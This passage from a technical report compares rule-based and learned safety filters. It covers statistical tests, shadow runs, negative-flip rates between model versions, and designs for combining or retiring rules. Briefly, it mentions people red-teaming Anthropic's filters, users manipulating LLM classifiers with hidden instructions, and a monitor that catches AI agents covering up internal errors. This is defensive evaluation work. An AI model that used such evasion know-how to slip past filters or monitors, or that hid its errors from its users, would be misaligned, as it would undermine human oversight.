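| All sensitive numbers | 785 | 165 | 120 | 130 | 7.1 | Rule |

For all sensitive messages, the test gives $(165-120)^2/(165+120)=2025/285=7.1$. If the filters were equally good, a result this large would occur less than 1% of the time. For cards alone, the model is clearly better by the same test.

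*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich preferred McNemar's test to a simple comparison of two proportions. The simple comparison treats the two filters' results as if they came from different messages. Here it would give a statistic of 4.8 instead of 7.1, because it ignores that most sensitive messages get the same verdict from both filters. Kübler and colleagues show that dropping every case on which two models agree does not change the evidence for a difference between them. A team testing for a difference can therefore review only the messages on which the filters disagree.

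The test measures only the balance of gains and losses, so a result near zero is not evidence that nothing was lost. If the model had found 165 new card numbers instead of 120, the statistic for all sensitive messages would be zero, but the company would still be letting through 165 messages that it used to stop. Each of these is a *negative flip*, a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

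The formula is also unreliable for small numbers. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares ways of detecting AI-written reviews, uses an exact version of the test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided exact version for anyone who wants to know only whether the new system is worse. It gives the probability of at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ coin flips:

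$$P=\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}$$

With five losses and no gains, this probability is 1 in 32, or about 3%. With four losses and no gains it is about 6%, so a type of harm with only four disagreements cannot reach the usual 5% threshold. If those four messages contained patients' medical records, the company should act without waiting for a fifth loss.

### Splitting the results by type of harm

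In the full week, the test shows that the rule does better even when all sensitive messages are counted together, but a smaller review can easily miss the difference. Suppose the company reviews a random tenth of the disagreement set and finds 14 lost messages with other sensitive numbers, 2 lost card numbers and 12 newly caught card numbers. Together, these are 16 losses and 12 gains, and the statistic is only 0.6, which is no evidence of a difference. But the other sensitive numbers alone account for 14 losses and no gains. This is very strong evidence of a difference, because it would happen by chance about once in 16,000 times.

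Kübler and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of the compressed language models they tested. Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, and the researchers wanted to know whether this made them less accurate. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B with weights stored in 8 bits, accuracy over all six benchmarks fell by 0.11 percentage points. The pooled test gave a *p*-value of 0.21, meaning that chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about 21% of the time. They also ran a "max drop" test, which picks out the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss. It computes

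$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

for each benchmark and takes the largest value. It then simulates coin flips to see how often the largest of the six would be that high by chance, which corrects for having picked the worst. The result was a *p*-value of 0.014. The researchers compared 17 model versions in all, so one result like this could still be luck. But an average over all six benchmarks would have given no reason to look further.

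A team should define its types of harm before it looks at the results. Kübler and colleagues point out that the max drop test depends on how one divides the data, and with enough small categories, some will show a loss by chance. Broad categories can hide a real loss. Suppose the company in the example put bank account numbers and card numbers into one category called "financial data". Even if the model missed all 50 bank account numbers that the rule used to catch, the category would have only 70 losses against 120 gains, and the test would favour the model.

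### Shadow runs in practice

Several companies offer or use shadow runs for filters, but mostly to count false alarms. Microsoft's *Learn about data loss prevention simulation mode* describes a case that closely resembles the invented one. A policy called "Protect Credit Cards v1" raises too many false positives. The administrator copies it, adjusts the copy and runs this "v2" in simulation for up to 15 days. If the changes work as intended, v2 replaces v1. Reviewers can open each item that v2 matched, but that list doesn't include messages that v1 catches and v2 misses. To find those, the administrator would have to compare v1's matches with v2's. Microsoft's *Validate policy behavior using simulation mode* lists limited and explainable false positives as one sign that a policy is ready.

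Amazon has offered a similar feature since April 2025, when AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) announced "detect mode" for its language-model filters, in which a filter reports what it finds without blocking it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends checking the results for both false positives and false negatives. Both checks are worthwhile, but a list of what the new filter found can't include what it missed.

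Amazon's log-only mode for AI agents can give the wrong number for measuring lost coverage. It runs new policies beside active ones and counts "decision flips", the requests whose outcome a new policy would have changed. AWS calls this count the key signal for deciding whether to activate the policy. But a new blocking policy can't change the outcome of a request that an active policy already blocks. If the company in the card example used this mode, the count would include the 120 messages that only the model flags but none of the 1,170 that only the rule flags.

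The company could still find the 1,170 by searching its logs for requests that the old rule blocked and the new policy did not match. It could also activate the new filter and switch the old one to log-only. The flip count would then include the lost messages, but only after the chatbot had sent them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) also reports refusals from Anthropic's shadow run of a new filter system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.073% for the previous generation of filters. That drop could mean fewer false alarms, fewer catches or both. (In the card example, the share of flagged messages also falls, from 0.2% to 0.095%.) Cunningham and colleagues therefore tested robustness separately. People spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past the filters and found one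 serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. This is a demanding test of the filters' intended coverage, but the attackers were seeking a set of specific dangerous answers, so it offers little information about harms outside that set.

GitHub checked for lost detections as well as false positives when it developed its AI password detector. The first version did reasonably well on hand-picked test cases but failed badly in some customers' repositories, which contained unusual file types. GitHub later ran each change on repositories from customers in its public preview and compared the alerts before and after. False positives fell by up to 94% in some organisations, and GitHub reported "very few missing real passwords". It concluded that recall had not suffered, but it didn't publish a count of the missing passwords. Both versions were learned filters, so the comparison can't show what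 happens when a model replaces a rule.

Zhang and Jiang describe a shadow run in which their new filter, Nous, ran beside an existing rule-based filter for at least 11 days and processed 30,204 actions by AI agents. The two filters agreed on 99.47% of them. Nous flagged 161 actions that the rules had allowed. The researchers counted 157 of these as real catches, and the other 4 were harmless. These 161 actions account for all the disagreement implied by the agreement rate, so the rules apparently blocked nothing that Nous would have allowed.

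This is encouraging, but less so if the old rules blocked few actions. If they blocked only ten, a filter that misses one in ten would still have a 35% chance of catching them all. Nous also contains 46 rules of its own, so it was not a purely learned replacement. Zhang reviewed only a sample of the new catches, and he already knew Nous's verdicts, which the researchers acknowledge could have biased him. Nous then replaced the old filter, and the researchers observed no regressions.

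A team that has built a new filter usually wants it to pass, so Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, set the criteria for the switch before reading the shadow data. Wu's filter checks what a system of AI agents sends to its user, looking for plausible text that covers up an internal error. It applies five hand-written checks and passes suspicious items to a language model. The first shadow run revealed a systematic false positive, which Wu fixed, and the next 26 days were clean. The filter then raised no alarms in 12 days of live operation. With no alarms to check, Wu reported its precision as undefined.

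A filter that flags little may also be broken. Wu found ten faults in the new filter, one of which was that its connection to live operation did nothing. Wu had also tested each hand-written check by disabling it and confirming that the past incident it was meant to catch got through. This is one person's project, and an AI system drafted the paper, but both precautions take little effort. A team with few disagreements in its shadow log should at least send some known harmful messages through both filters to check that they are running.

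### What a shadow run can't find

A shadow run contains only what happened while it lasted. If a kind of leak occurs once a year on average, a 15-day run has about a 4% chance of including one. To test for such rare leaks, a team needs messages written for the test or saved from earlier incidents.

Traffic also changes, and Sandoval and Topcu (2026) note in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that safety classifiers get worse as it does. They tested a tool that uses a classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong under the company's own policy. It detected all ten simulated attack campaigns, each with a type of harm that wasn't used in the tool's training. A tool like this could help after the switch, but the shadow run can't include attacks that nobody has tried yet.

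The old rule may also deter attacks. Scammers who have learned that a service blocks shortened links will mostly stop sending them, so a shadow run will contain few such messages and show little loss. Once the company switches off the rule, scammers may notice and start again. If the company logs which messages the old rule would have blocked for some time after the switch, it can see whether they are becoming more common.

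Reviewing disagreements exposes staff to a lot of sensitive data. About 14% of the messages that only the rule flags contain sensitive numbers, compared with 0.12% of all messages. The company can limit who sees these messages, hide most of the digits when reviewers can judge from the surrounding text, and delete the sample afterwards. Microsoft, for example, keeps simulation data for 30 days. Stricter limits may be right for medical or legal messages, but then reviewers will have less information to judge by.

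Finally, the disagreement set leaves out harmful cases that both filters miss, of which the card example has 130. Without them, the company can't calculate either filter's true recall, though they aren't collateral losses because the old rule missed them too. Zhang and Jiang could count such cases because their benchmark had labels. Of 60 scenarios in which an attacker took control of an agent, only the filter's main layers caught 11, only its final layer caught 30, both caught 15 and neither caught 4.

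The number that both filters miss can't be estimated reliably from the other three, because two filters' errors are usually related. If they were unrelated, the number would be about $bc/a$, where $a$ is the number that both catch and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers that only one or the other catches. Ecologists use the same method to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. For Zhang and Jiang's scenarios it gives $11\times30/15=22$, when the true number is 4. For the card numbers in the example it gives $20\times120/780\approx3$, when the true number is 80. The only dependable way to find what both filters miss is therefore to look at messages that neither has flagged. Even that would miss some of the 16 incidents, out of 24 in the system's history, that Wu's filter could not have caught, because the system had stopped working and produced no text to review.

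## Negative flips: measuring and reducing regressions between model versions

Software engineers call it a *regression* when an update breaks something that used to work. A machine-learning model can have regressions even if it makes fewer mistakes than the previous version, because some of its mistakes may be new. Researchers measure these new mistakes by comparing the two versions case by case, and have developed several training methods that reduce them. Almost all of this research compares one learned model with another. The measure works just as well when the old version is a rule, but most of the training methods don't.

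### The negative flip rate

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the *negative flip rate* for image classifiers. For $N$ test cases with correct answers $y_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{old}_i=y_i \text{ and } \text{new}_i\neq y_i\bigr]$$

where $\text{old}_i$ and $\text{new}_i$ are the two versions' answers. The positive flip rate (PFR) counts the opposite, cases that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right. Cases that both versions get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy, so

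$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}}=\mathrm{PFR}-\mathrm{NFR}$$

A new version that gains one percentage point in accuracy could have fixed 1% of cases and broken none, or fixed 11% and broken 10%.

In the card-number example, the model catches 120 of the 1,000 card messages that the old filter missed, and misses 20 that the old filter caught. The positive flip rate is 12% and the negative flip rate is 2%, so recall rises by ten points. Across all 1,200 sensitive messages, the rates are 10% and 13.75%, so recall falls by 3.75 points.

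The rate depends heavily on which cases are in the test set. As a share of all one million messages, the same 165 losses are only 0.0165%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses a different denominator, the cases that the old version got right, which here would give 165 out of 950, or 17.4%.

A new model that makes many mistakes will also tend to have many flips. To allow for this, Yan and colleagues divide the flip rate by the rate they would expect if the two versions' errors were unrelated:

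$$\mathrm{NFR}_{\text{rel}}=\frac{\mathrm{NFR}}{(1-\text{error}_{\text{old}})\times\text{error}_{\text{new}}}$$

For card messages, the expected rate is $0.8\times0.1=8\%$, so the actual rate of 2% gives a relative rate of 25%. For all sensitive messages, the relative rate is 71%, so the model's misses are much closer to independent of what the rule caught.

### How many cases flip

Yan and colleagues tested image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, did the same for BERT, a language model from 2018, on GLUE, a set of language tasks. In one of these, QQP, the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing.

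Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to attacks in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. They took seven published image classifiers that resist small, deliberate alterations to a picture, and numbered them from least to most robust. For each model and each of 2,000 test images, a program searched for an alteration that would fool the model. A *robustness negative flip* is an image for which the search failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one.

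| Study | Update | Tested on | Change in accuracy (points) | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | ResNet-18, trained again | ImageNet | −0.05 | 6.44% |
| Yan and colleagues | ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | ImageNet | +4.39 | 4.89% |
| Yan and colleagues | ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | ImageNet | +7.38 | 4.03% |
| Xie and colleagues | BERT base, trained again | Seven GLUE tasks | −0.53 | 4.31% |
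| Xie and colleagues | BERT base to BERT large | Seven GLUE tasks | +1.45 | 4.57% |
| Xie and colleagues | BERT base to BERT large | QQP only | +0.35 | 2.82% |
| Angioni and colleagues | Model 3 to model 5 | Attacked images | +0.90 | 6.30% |
| Angioni and colleagues | Model 1 to model 7 | Attacked images | +7.45 | 3.25% |

Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 introduced roughly one new error for every two it fixed. On QQP, the number of cases the larger BERT newly got wrong was about eight times its net gain in correct cases. Among the robust classifiers, every switch to a more robust model made about 2% to 6% of the images newly vulnerable to attack. An attacker who tries many inputs needs to find only one of these, so higher average robustness may offer little protection.

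Training the same model again on the same data flips 4% to 6% of cases, because training involves random choices. Different runs make about the same number of errors, but on different cases. Yan and colleagues also compared two copies of a larger network, ResNet-152, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. A flip rate of a few percent is therefore normal between learned models and doesn't show by itself that the new model has stopped handling a whole type of case.

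### Distillation from the old model

*Distillation* trains a new model to imitate the scores of another model as well as to give the right answers. Ordinary distillation copies the old model's mistakes along with everything else. Yan and colleagues therefore proposed *focal distillation*, which gives more weight to the cases the old model got right. For each training case:

1. Run the old model and record its score for every category.
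2. Check whether its highest-scoring category is correct.
3. Measure the distance $D$ between the old model's scores and the new model's.
4. Multiply the distance by a weight and add it to the usual penalty for wrong answers.

The total penalty for case $i$ is

$$-\log p_{\text{new}}(y_i)+\bigl[\alpha+\beta\cdot\mathbf{1}(\text{old}_i=y_i)\bigr]\,D_i$$

In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 1 and $\beta$ was 5, so the weight was 6 where the old model was right and 1 where it was wrong.

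When Yan and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 with this penalty, flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, and the error rate rose by only 0.18 points. The penalty reduced accuracy more in an actual upgrade, to ResNet-50. Flips fell from 4.89% to 2.92%, but the error rate rose from 25.85% to 26.53%, which erased about 15% of the upgrade's accuracy gain.

Imitating the old model only where it was right ($\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$) reduced flips to 5.25%, while ordinary distillation ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$) reduced them to 3.90%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the cases, including its mistakes. Emphasising the correct cases too heavily ($\beta=20$) led to more flips than no treatment at all.

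Xie and colleagues used a similar method on BERT, applying the extra penalty only to training cases that the new model was currently flipping. This reduced flips by 31% when they retrained the same model and by 36% when they moved to the larger one. Average accuracy also rose, but they trained the distilled models for longer, which may explain part of the gain. But when they retrained the same model, flips increased on two of the seven tasks.

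Angioni and colleagues found a more serious side effect when they applied focal distillation to ten updates of robust classifiers, training on ordinary images. On average, ordinary flips fell by 1.58 percentage points and robustness flips rose by 11.05. In the worst case, ordinary flips fell from 3.27% to 1.12%, while robustness flips rose from 5.25% to 40.35%. A team that measured only ordinary flips would have considered that update one of the safest in the study. The researchers didn't test the extra training on ordinary images without distillation, so that training may have caused most of the increase in robustness flips.

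Angioni and colleagues then developed a method that trains a model on attacked images and teaches it to imitate both the old model and the more robust new one. On average, both kinds of flip fell slightly, ordinary flips by 1.00 point and robustness flips by 0.18 points, but robust accuracy also fell by 0.29 points.

### Ensembles and weight interpolation

An *ensemble* runs several models on the same case and combines their outputs, which cancels out many of the individual models' random errors. Yan and colleagues found a negative flip rate of 1.70% between two ensembles of 16 ResNet-18 models each. Accuracy also improved by about four points over a single model. Running 16 models takes 16 times as much computation, so Yan and colleagues regard ensembles as a target for more efficient methods rather than a practical solution.

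Xie and colleagues combined the predictions of five new BERT models by voting. This reduced negative flips by 56% when the new models were of the same type as the old one, but by only 21% when they were of the larger type. Distillation did better in the second case, perhaps because, unlike voting, it uses information from the old model.

*Weight interpolation* has no such running cost. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, studied text classifiers that developers update because they have more training data. Their method has three steps:

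1. Start from the old model and continue training it on the old and new data together.
2. Average the weights of the old and the new model, $\theta=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$.
3. Try different values of $\alpha$ and pick the one with the fewest flips that keeps the accuracy of a normally trained model.

The third step needs no further training, so a team could quickly adjust $\alpha$ if users complained about regressions.

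On Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, the old model was 82.8% accurate. Normal retraining raised this to 86.2% with 3.0% negative flips, while interpolation reached 85.5% with 0.8%. On a set of requests to a voice assistant, interpolation reduced flips from 3.3% to 1.4% without lowering accuracy. The results were less consistent when the update added new categories. In a test with news articles, where the old model covered three topics and the new one four, interpolation produced no fewer flips than normal retraining.

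Interpolation only works if both models have the same architecture and the new one is trained starting from the old one's weights. When Schumann and colleagues interpolated towards a model they had trained separately, accuracy collapsed between the two models.

### Margin-preserving training

New categories often cause flips because they can score higher than the correct old one. The new model may score a picture that the old model correctly recognised as a cat slightly higher for the new category "dog". New categories tend to shrink the *margin*, which is the gap between the score of the correct category and the highest score of any other.

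Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, protect the margins of the old categories in this way:

1. Train a reference model on all categories in the normal way.
2. Train the final model with a fixed bonus $k$ added to the score of every new category.
3. During that training, use focal distillation from both the old model and the reference model.
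4. Remove the bonus when training is finished.

The bonus raises the scores of new categories during training, so the final model can recognise them without giving them very high scores itself. The old categories get no bonus, so the model has to learn wider margins for them. Once the bonus is removed, the new categories score lower, and the model mistakes fewer old-category cases for new ones.

Ricci and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with an old model that covered 500 categories and a new one that covered 1,000. Normal training produced 9.15% negative flips and an error rate of 32.88%. Their method reduced flips to 6.09% with a nearly identical error rate of 32.76%. A variant with another distance between scores had slightly fewer flips, 6.02%, but an error rate of 34.12%. Without distillation, the bonus reduced flips to 7.71% but raised the error rate to 34.13%, because the model did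 worse on the new categories. The reference model from the first step limits this loss, but teams have to train this additional model. They also have to find a suitable $k$ for each dataset.

A learned filter is in a similar position when its developers add a category of harm, such as fraud, to a model that already recognises hate speech and threats. Ricci and colleagues tested their method only on image classifiers, so it is uncertain how well it would work on such a filter.

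### Updates of language models

*MUSCLE* (2024) tested a "compatibility adapter", an addition that developers train to bring a new language model closer to its predecessor. On classification tasks, it reduced negative flips by 40% in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The reduction was only 1% to 5% in the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, which differed greatly in ability. Phi 1 got only 3.4% of mathematics problems right, so there were few correct answers to preserve. On those problems, the adapter reduced negative flips by 2% and lowered accuracy somewhat.

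Companies also train language models on people's preferences between answers, to make them more helpful or less harmful. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied negative flips caused by this training. Open-ended answers are seldom simply right or wrong, so *FlipGuard* counts a negative flip when a judge prefers the answer the model gave before the training. For example, a model that used to answer "What are the toughest questions in the world?" may become too cautious to answer it.

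The method varies with the training algorithm. In DPO, which trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, the method compares the probabilities that the old and current models give to the chosen answer. It adds a penalty to push the current model's probability back up only if that probability has fallen by more than a small tolerance. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo picked the old or the new model's answer. The rest were ties.

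| Dataset | Old preferred, DPO | Old preferred, with FlipGuard | New preferred, DPO | New preferred, with FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general) | 39.9 | 31.9 | 35.4 | 45.9 |
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless) | 32.2 | 28.3 | 50.0 | 44.1 |
| Summarization | 48.2 | 23.1 | 27.2 | 56.8 |
| CVALUES (safety, in Chinese) | 53.6 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 51.4 |

FlipGuard reduced negative flips on all four datasets and increased positive ones on three. But on HH-RLHF, the new model won less often with FlipGuard than without it.

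The negative flip rate also depends greatly on the judge. For UltraFeedback with plain DPO, it was 24.1% with Llama 3 70B as the judge, 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and 55.9% with a reward model (a model trained to score answers). A team that uses a language model to label its filter's test cases should therefore expect its flip rate to change with the labeller.

Zhu and colleagues also found losses on tasks they weren't training for. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 39.9% to 5.5%. With FlipGuard, it fell only to 24.7%, even though the method doesn't target mathematics. So imitating the old model can help preserve abilities that nobody was monitoring, although much of the mathematical ability was still lost here.

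More recently, researchers have looked for flips after the update. Sheng and Lu compared six pairs of openly available models, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The old versions solved between 121 and 296 programming problems from MBPP, depending on the pair, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those. Sheng and Lu wanted to predict flips without knowing the correct answers, for example from the new model's low confidence or a large difference between the two models' probabilities.

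No signal worked best on every task. Confidence was the most useful on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while differences in probability helped more often on harder mathematics and code. Combining several of the differences between versions rarely helped. Yan and colleagues had found something similar for images, where flipped cases were more uncertain on average but not clearly distinguishable from the rest. Sheng and Lu also show that a system can send risky cases back to the old model, but so far this is only a demonstration. Their signals require access to a model's internal values, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

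### When the old version is a rule

A team can calculate a flip rate for a rule and its replacement from labels and two lists of verdicts, but distillation relies on the old model's scores. A classifier that scores one message 0.55 and another 0.99 has flagged both, but the scores show much higher confidence in the second. A regular expression provides only a verdict for each message.

If only the rule's verdicts are available, the closest equivalent to distillation is to penalise the new model for disagreeing with them. If the team does this only where the rule was right, the verdict matches the label, so the penalty just gives those examples extra weight in training. Yan and colleagues tried this reweighting as a simple baseline. It reduced flips only from 6.44% to 5.72% on ImageNet, and increased them from 7.77% to 11.07% on the iNaturalist image collection.

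If the team copies all the verdicts, it copies the false alarms as well. Take a harmless message with an order number that the digit rule blocks. The label pushes the model's harm score $s$ towards 0, and the rule's verdict, with weight $\alpha$, pushes it towards 1. The total penalty is

$$-\log(1-s)-\alpha\log s$$

which is lowest at $s=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha=1$, the best score is 0.5, so the model is left undecided about each of the 1,050 false alarms a week. A larger $\alpha$ brings them back, and a much smaller one removes most of the rule's influence.

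A bank account number labelled "not card" gets the same penalty as an order number. No choice of $\alpha$ or $\beta$ can make the model keep blocking the first while allowing the second, unless it happens to treat them differently for some other reason. The team would have to label the bank account number as harmful, and the model could then learn from that label through ordinary training, without distillation.

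Ensembles can still reduce random misses, such as the 20 card numbers that the rule caught and the model didn't. But voting won't recover the bank account numbers, because five models that all look for payment cards will all let them through. Ensembles also worked less well when BERT changed size, which suggests that voting helps less as the new version becomes more different from the old one, and a language model has very little in common with a regular expression. Weight interpolation is impossible because a rule has no weights.

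All these methods become more useful once a learned filter is in place and the team updates it. For example, distillation might have limited the fall in Llama Guard's recall on data protection violations, provided the training data included such violations.

A limit on negative flips is easier to apply to a rule than to a model in training. Xie and colleagues originally wanted training to minimise errors while keeping the negative flip rate at zero or below some maximum. They used distillation instead because training needs a measure that changes smoothly with the model's weights, and the flip rate doesn't. But a team that only has to choose a threshold, or between finished models, can count the flips for each option.

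*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images. To let the model decline unanswerable questions, its developers add a component that can only keep the model's answer or replace it with a refusal. They set the threshold for refusing by measuring how many previously correct answers the model would lose on images not used in training. A team replacing a rule could similarly lower the new filter's threshold until it misses at most, say, 1% of the harmful messages the rule caught, then check whether the additional false alarms are acceptable.

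Such a limit covers only the cases that someone has labelled as harmful. If the company in the card example labels its million messages "card" or "not card", it will count 20 negative flips and 1,270 positive ones. The positive flips will include the 145 lost messages with other sensitive numbers. If it uses the labels "sensitive" and "not sensitive" instead, those 145 will count as negative flips, making 165 negative and 1,125 positive. The company would also need a separate limit for each type of harm, since the model could miss every bank account number and stay within a loose overall limit.

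## Keeping, narrowing, combining or retiring the rule

Once a team knows what a new filter would let through, it has to decide what to do with the old rule. It can keep the rule beside the new filter, narrow it, let the new filter overrule it, or delete it. The card-number example specifies which messages each filter flags, so these options are easy to compare.

### Six ways to filter the same messages

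The table covers one week, in which 1,200 messages contain sensitive numbers. The last column gives the collateral loss compared with the original rule.

| Block a message if | Cards blocked | Other sensitive blocked | All sensitive blocked | Harmless blocked | Collateral loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule flags it | 800 | 150 | 950 | 1,050 | 0 |
| The model flags it | 900 | 5 | 905 | 45 | 165 |
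| Both flag it | 780 | 5 | 785 | 45 | 165 |
| Either flags it | 920 | 150 | 1,070 | 1,050 | 0 |
| The narrowed rule flags it | 800 | 105 | 905 | 105 | 45 |
| The narrowed rule or the model flags it | 920 | 105 | 1,025 | at most 150 | 45 |

The rule catches 950 sensitive messages and the model catches another 120, so together they catch 1,070. Adding the model causes no new false alarms here, because the rule already flags all 45 harmless messages that the model flags. A real model would probably add a few.

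The narrowed rule still matches 13 to 19 digits in a row, but only if they pass the Luhn checksum test for payment card numbers. The test starts at the right-hand end, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. A number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, which developers often use as a test number, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes. With any other last digit it would fail, so an arbitrary number has a one in ten chance of passing.

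The figures for the narrowed rule rest on these assumptions:

- All 800 card numbers pass, because nobody mistyped one.
- All 100 device and identity numbers pass, because they are of kinds that use the same checksum. Examples are the 15-digit IMEI numbers of mobile phones and South Africa's 13-digit identity numbers.
- Bank account numbers don't use this checksum, so only 5 of the 50 pass by chance.
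- Order numbers don't use it either, so about 105 of the 1,050 harmless messages pass by chance.

That makes 905 sensitive messages and 105 harmless ones. The model adds 120 card numbers, which brings the sensitive total to 1,025. It could also add up to 45 false alarms, depending on how many of its own are among the 105. (The sensitive total could reach 1,030 if the five other sensitive numbers that the model flags are all bank account numbers that fail the test.)

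The second assumption matters most. If the device and identity numbers had no such checksum, only 10 of the 100 would pass, and the narrowed rule and the model together would catch about 935 sensitive messages, just 30 more than the model alone. If the company's order numbers used the checksum, narrowing the rule would not remove the false alarms they cause. The company can check both possibilities by running the checksum test on messages the rule has already blocked.

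The narrowed rule also catches phone identifiers, but only because they use the same checksum as payment cards. An engineer who later made the rule stricter, for example by requiring the first digits to match a known card issuer, could lose most of this incidental coverage.

With these figures, adding the narrowed rule to the model stops 120 more leaks a week and blocks at most 105 more harmless messages. Keeping the full rule would stop another 45 leaks, all of them bank account numbers, but block at least 900 more harmless messages, or at least 20 for each extra leak stopped. The full rule is worth keeping only if the company considers a leaked bank account number at least 20 times as bad as a blocked harmless message. The company could also write a separate check for bank account numbers.

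*CuraWeb* (2026) describes a collection of web pages for training language models. Its developers found that standard rules, tuned on general web text, removed too much specialised material, so they measured each rule's precision on a sample of pages and narrowed the rules accordingly. Pages about mathematics, science and code now skip the rules and go straight to a learned filter. On the developers' sample, the revised rules had a precision of 90% and kept 90% to 95% of the high-quality pages. Precision here refers to text quality, so removing a well-written scam probably counts as an error and a reason to loosen the rule.

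### Combining two filters

"Block if either flags" can't lose anything that the rule caught. With $R$ for what the rule flags, $M$ for what the model flags and $H$ for the harmful cases, its collateral loss is

$$(R\cap H)\setminus(R\cup M)=\varnothing$$

Blocking a message only when both the rule and the model flag it has the same collateral loss as deleting the rule, because any message the rule catches still gets through if the model doesn't flag it. This option also misses the 120 card numbers that only the model flags, so it stops fewer sensitive messages than either filter alone.

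Teams that have a model review whatever the rule flags are using this second design, though they may not think of it as a combination. mySociety suggests this for its parliamentary data, with fast rules to find likely items and a language model to remove the false positives. It saves a lot of computation. In the card example, the model would review 2,000 messages a week instead of a million, but it would release 165 sensitive messages along with 1,005 harmless ones. The hybrid verifier in reinforcement learning had the same weakness.

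*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another version, used to prepare training data for a language model. For code, some hand-written conditions took effect only when a learned quality score was also low, so a file with a high score stayed in the collection even if it met those conditions.

A reviewing model is safer if it must find a positive reason to release a message. In the card example, the model releases any message that does not contain a card number. The company could instead let it release a message only if it identifies the number as an order number. Sensitive numbers that nobody had anticipated, such as bank account numbers, would then stay blocked by default. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the harmless messages and never mistakes a sensitive number for an order number. The company would then block all 950 sensitive messages that the rule caught but only 105 harmless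 ones. A real model would make some mistakes, and a sender could disguise a bank account number as an order number.

### Fixed rules that override a model

Some developers give the rule the final decision. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a guide for programmers, shows how to do this for online comments. Claude first classifies each comment as "safe", "review" or "block" and gives its reasons. Ordinary code then searches the comment for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses. A match changes the verdict to "block", and no rule can make a verdict milder.

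In one example, a comment praises a product and gives an email address for "a special deal". Claude classifies it as safe, reasoning that it is promotional but doesn't appear harmful. The code blocks the comment because it contains an email address, and stores Claude's reasoning with the final verdict.

Temporal recommends the design because language models can make things up, and because users can manipulate them with instructions hidden in a message. These instructions don't affect a regular expression, although a user can still avoid a match by spelling out the "at" in an email address.

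The design also produces useful data, because a log of overrides contains exactly the messages that only the rule blocks. A team that later considered retiring the rule could review this log instead of setting up a shadow run.

Overrides keep all of the rule's false alarms, though. Temporal reserves overrides for clear-cut violations, but even its email rule would block a comment that quotes a shop's public support address. Overrides work best when nearly every match is a real violation. The narrowed digit rule is therefore much more suitable as an override than the original, since 90% of the messages it flags are sensitive, compared with 48% for the original.

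### Rules written by a language model

A language model can also write rules that run as ordinary code, as quickly and consistently as any other rules. mySociety's program for sorting parliamentary motions classified 13,000 of them in 4 seconds after it was translated into a faster programming language.

To write the rules, mySociety had a language model label 2,000 motions by topic, set half of them aside for testing, and ran a loop on the other half:

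1. Apply the current rules and compare the results with the labels.
2. For every missing label, have the model write a new regular expression that would assign it.
3. For every wrong label, have the model rewrite the expressions that caused it.
4. Repeat until the rules and the labels agree.

At first the loop got stuck because the model kept writing overly general rules and then trying to narrow them. The loop worked better with fewer topics.

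The third step systematically removes unplanned coverage, because the model rewrites every expression that matches something outside its label. If a team built a card filter this way, with the labels "card" and "not card", the model would narrow any rule that matched a bank account number in the training set.

In one comparison, generated rules caught far less than human-written ones. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that writes rules for finding malicious emails. The researchers work for Sublime Security, which developed the system. For each test, they removed one human-written rule from the system's knowledge base, gave the system one malicious email that the rule would have caught, and asked it for a new rule. They then ran both rules on about 45,000 emails that users had submitted over 14 days. The table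 shows how many emails the rules flagged.

| | Human rule, malicious | Human rule, harmless | Generated rule, malicious | Generated rule, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
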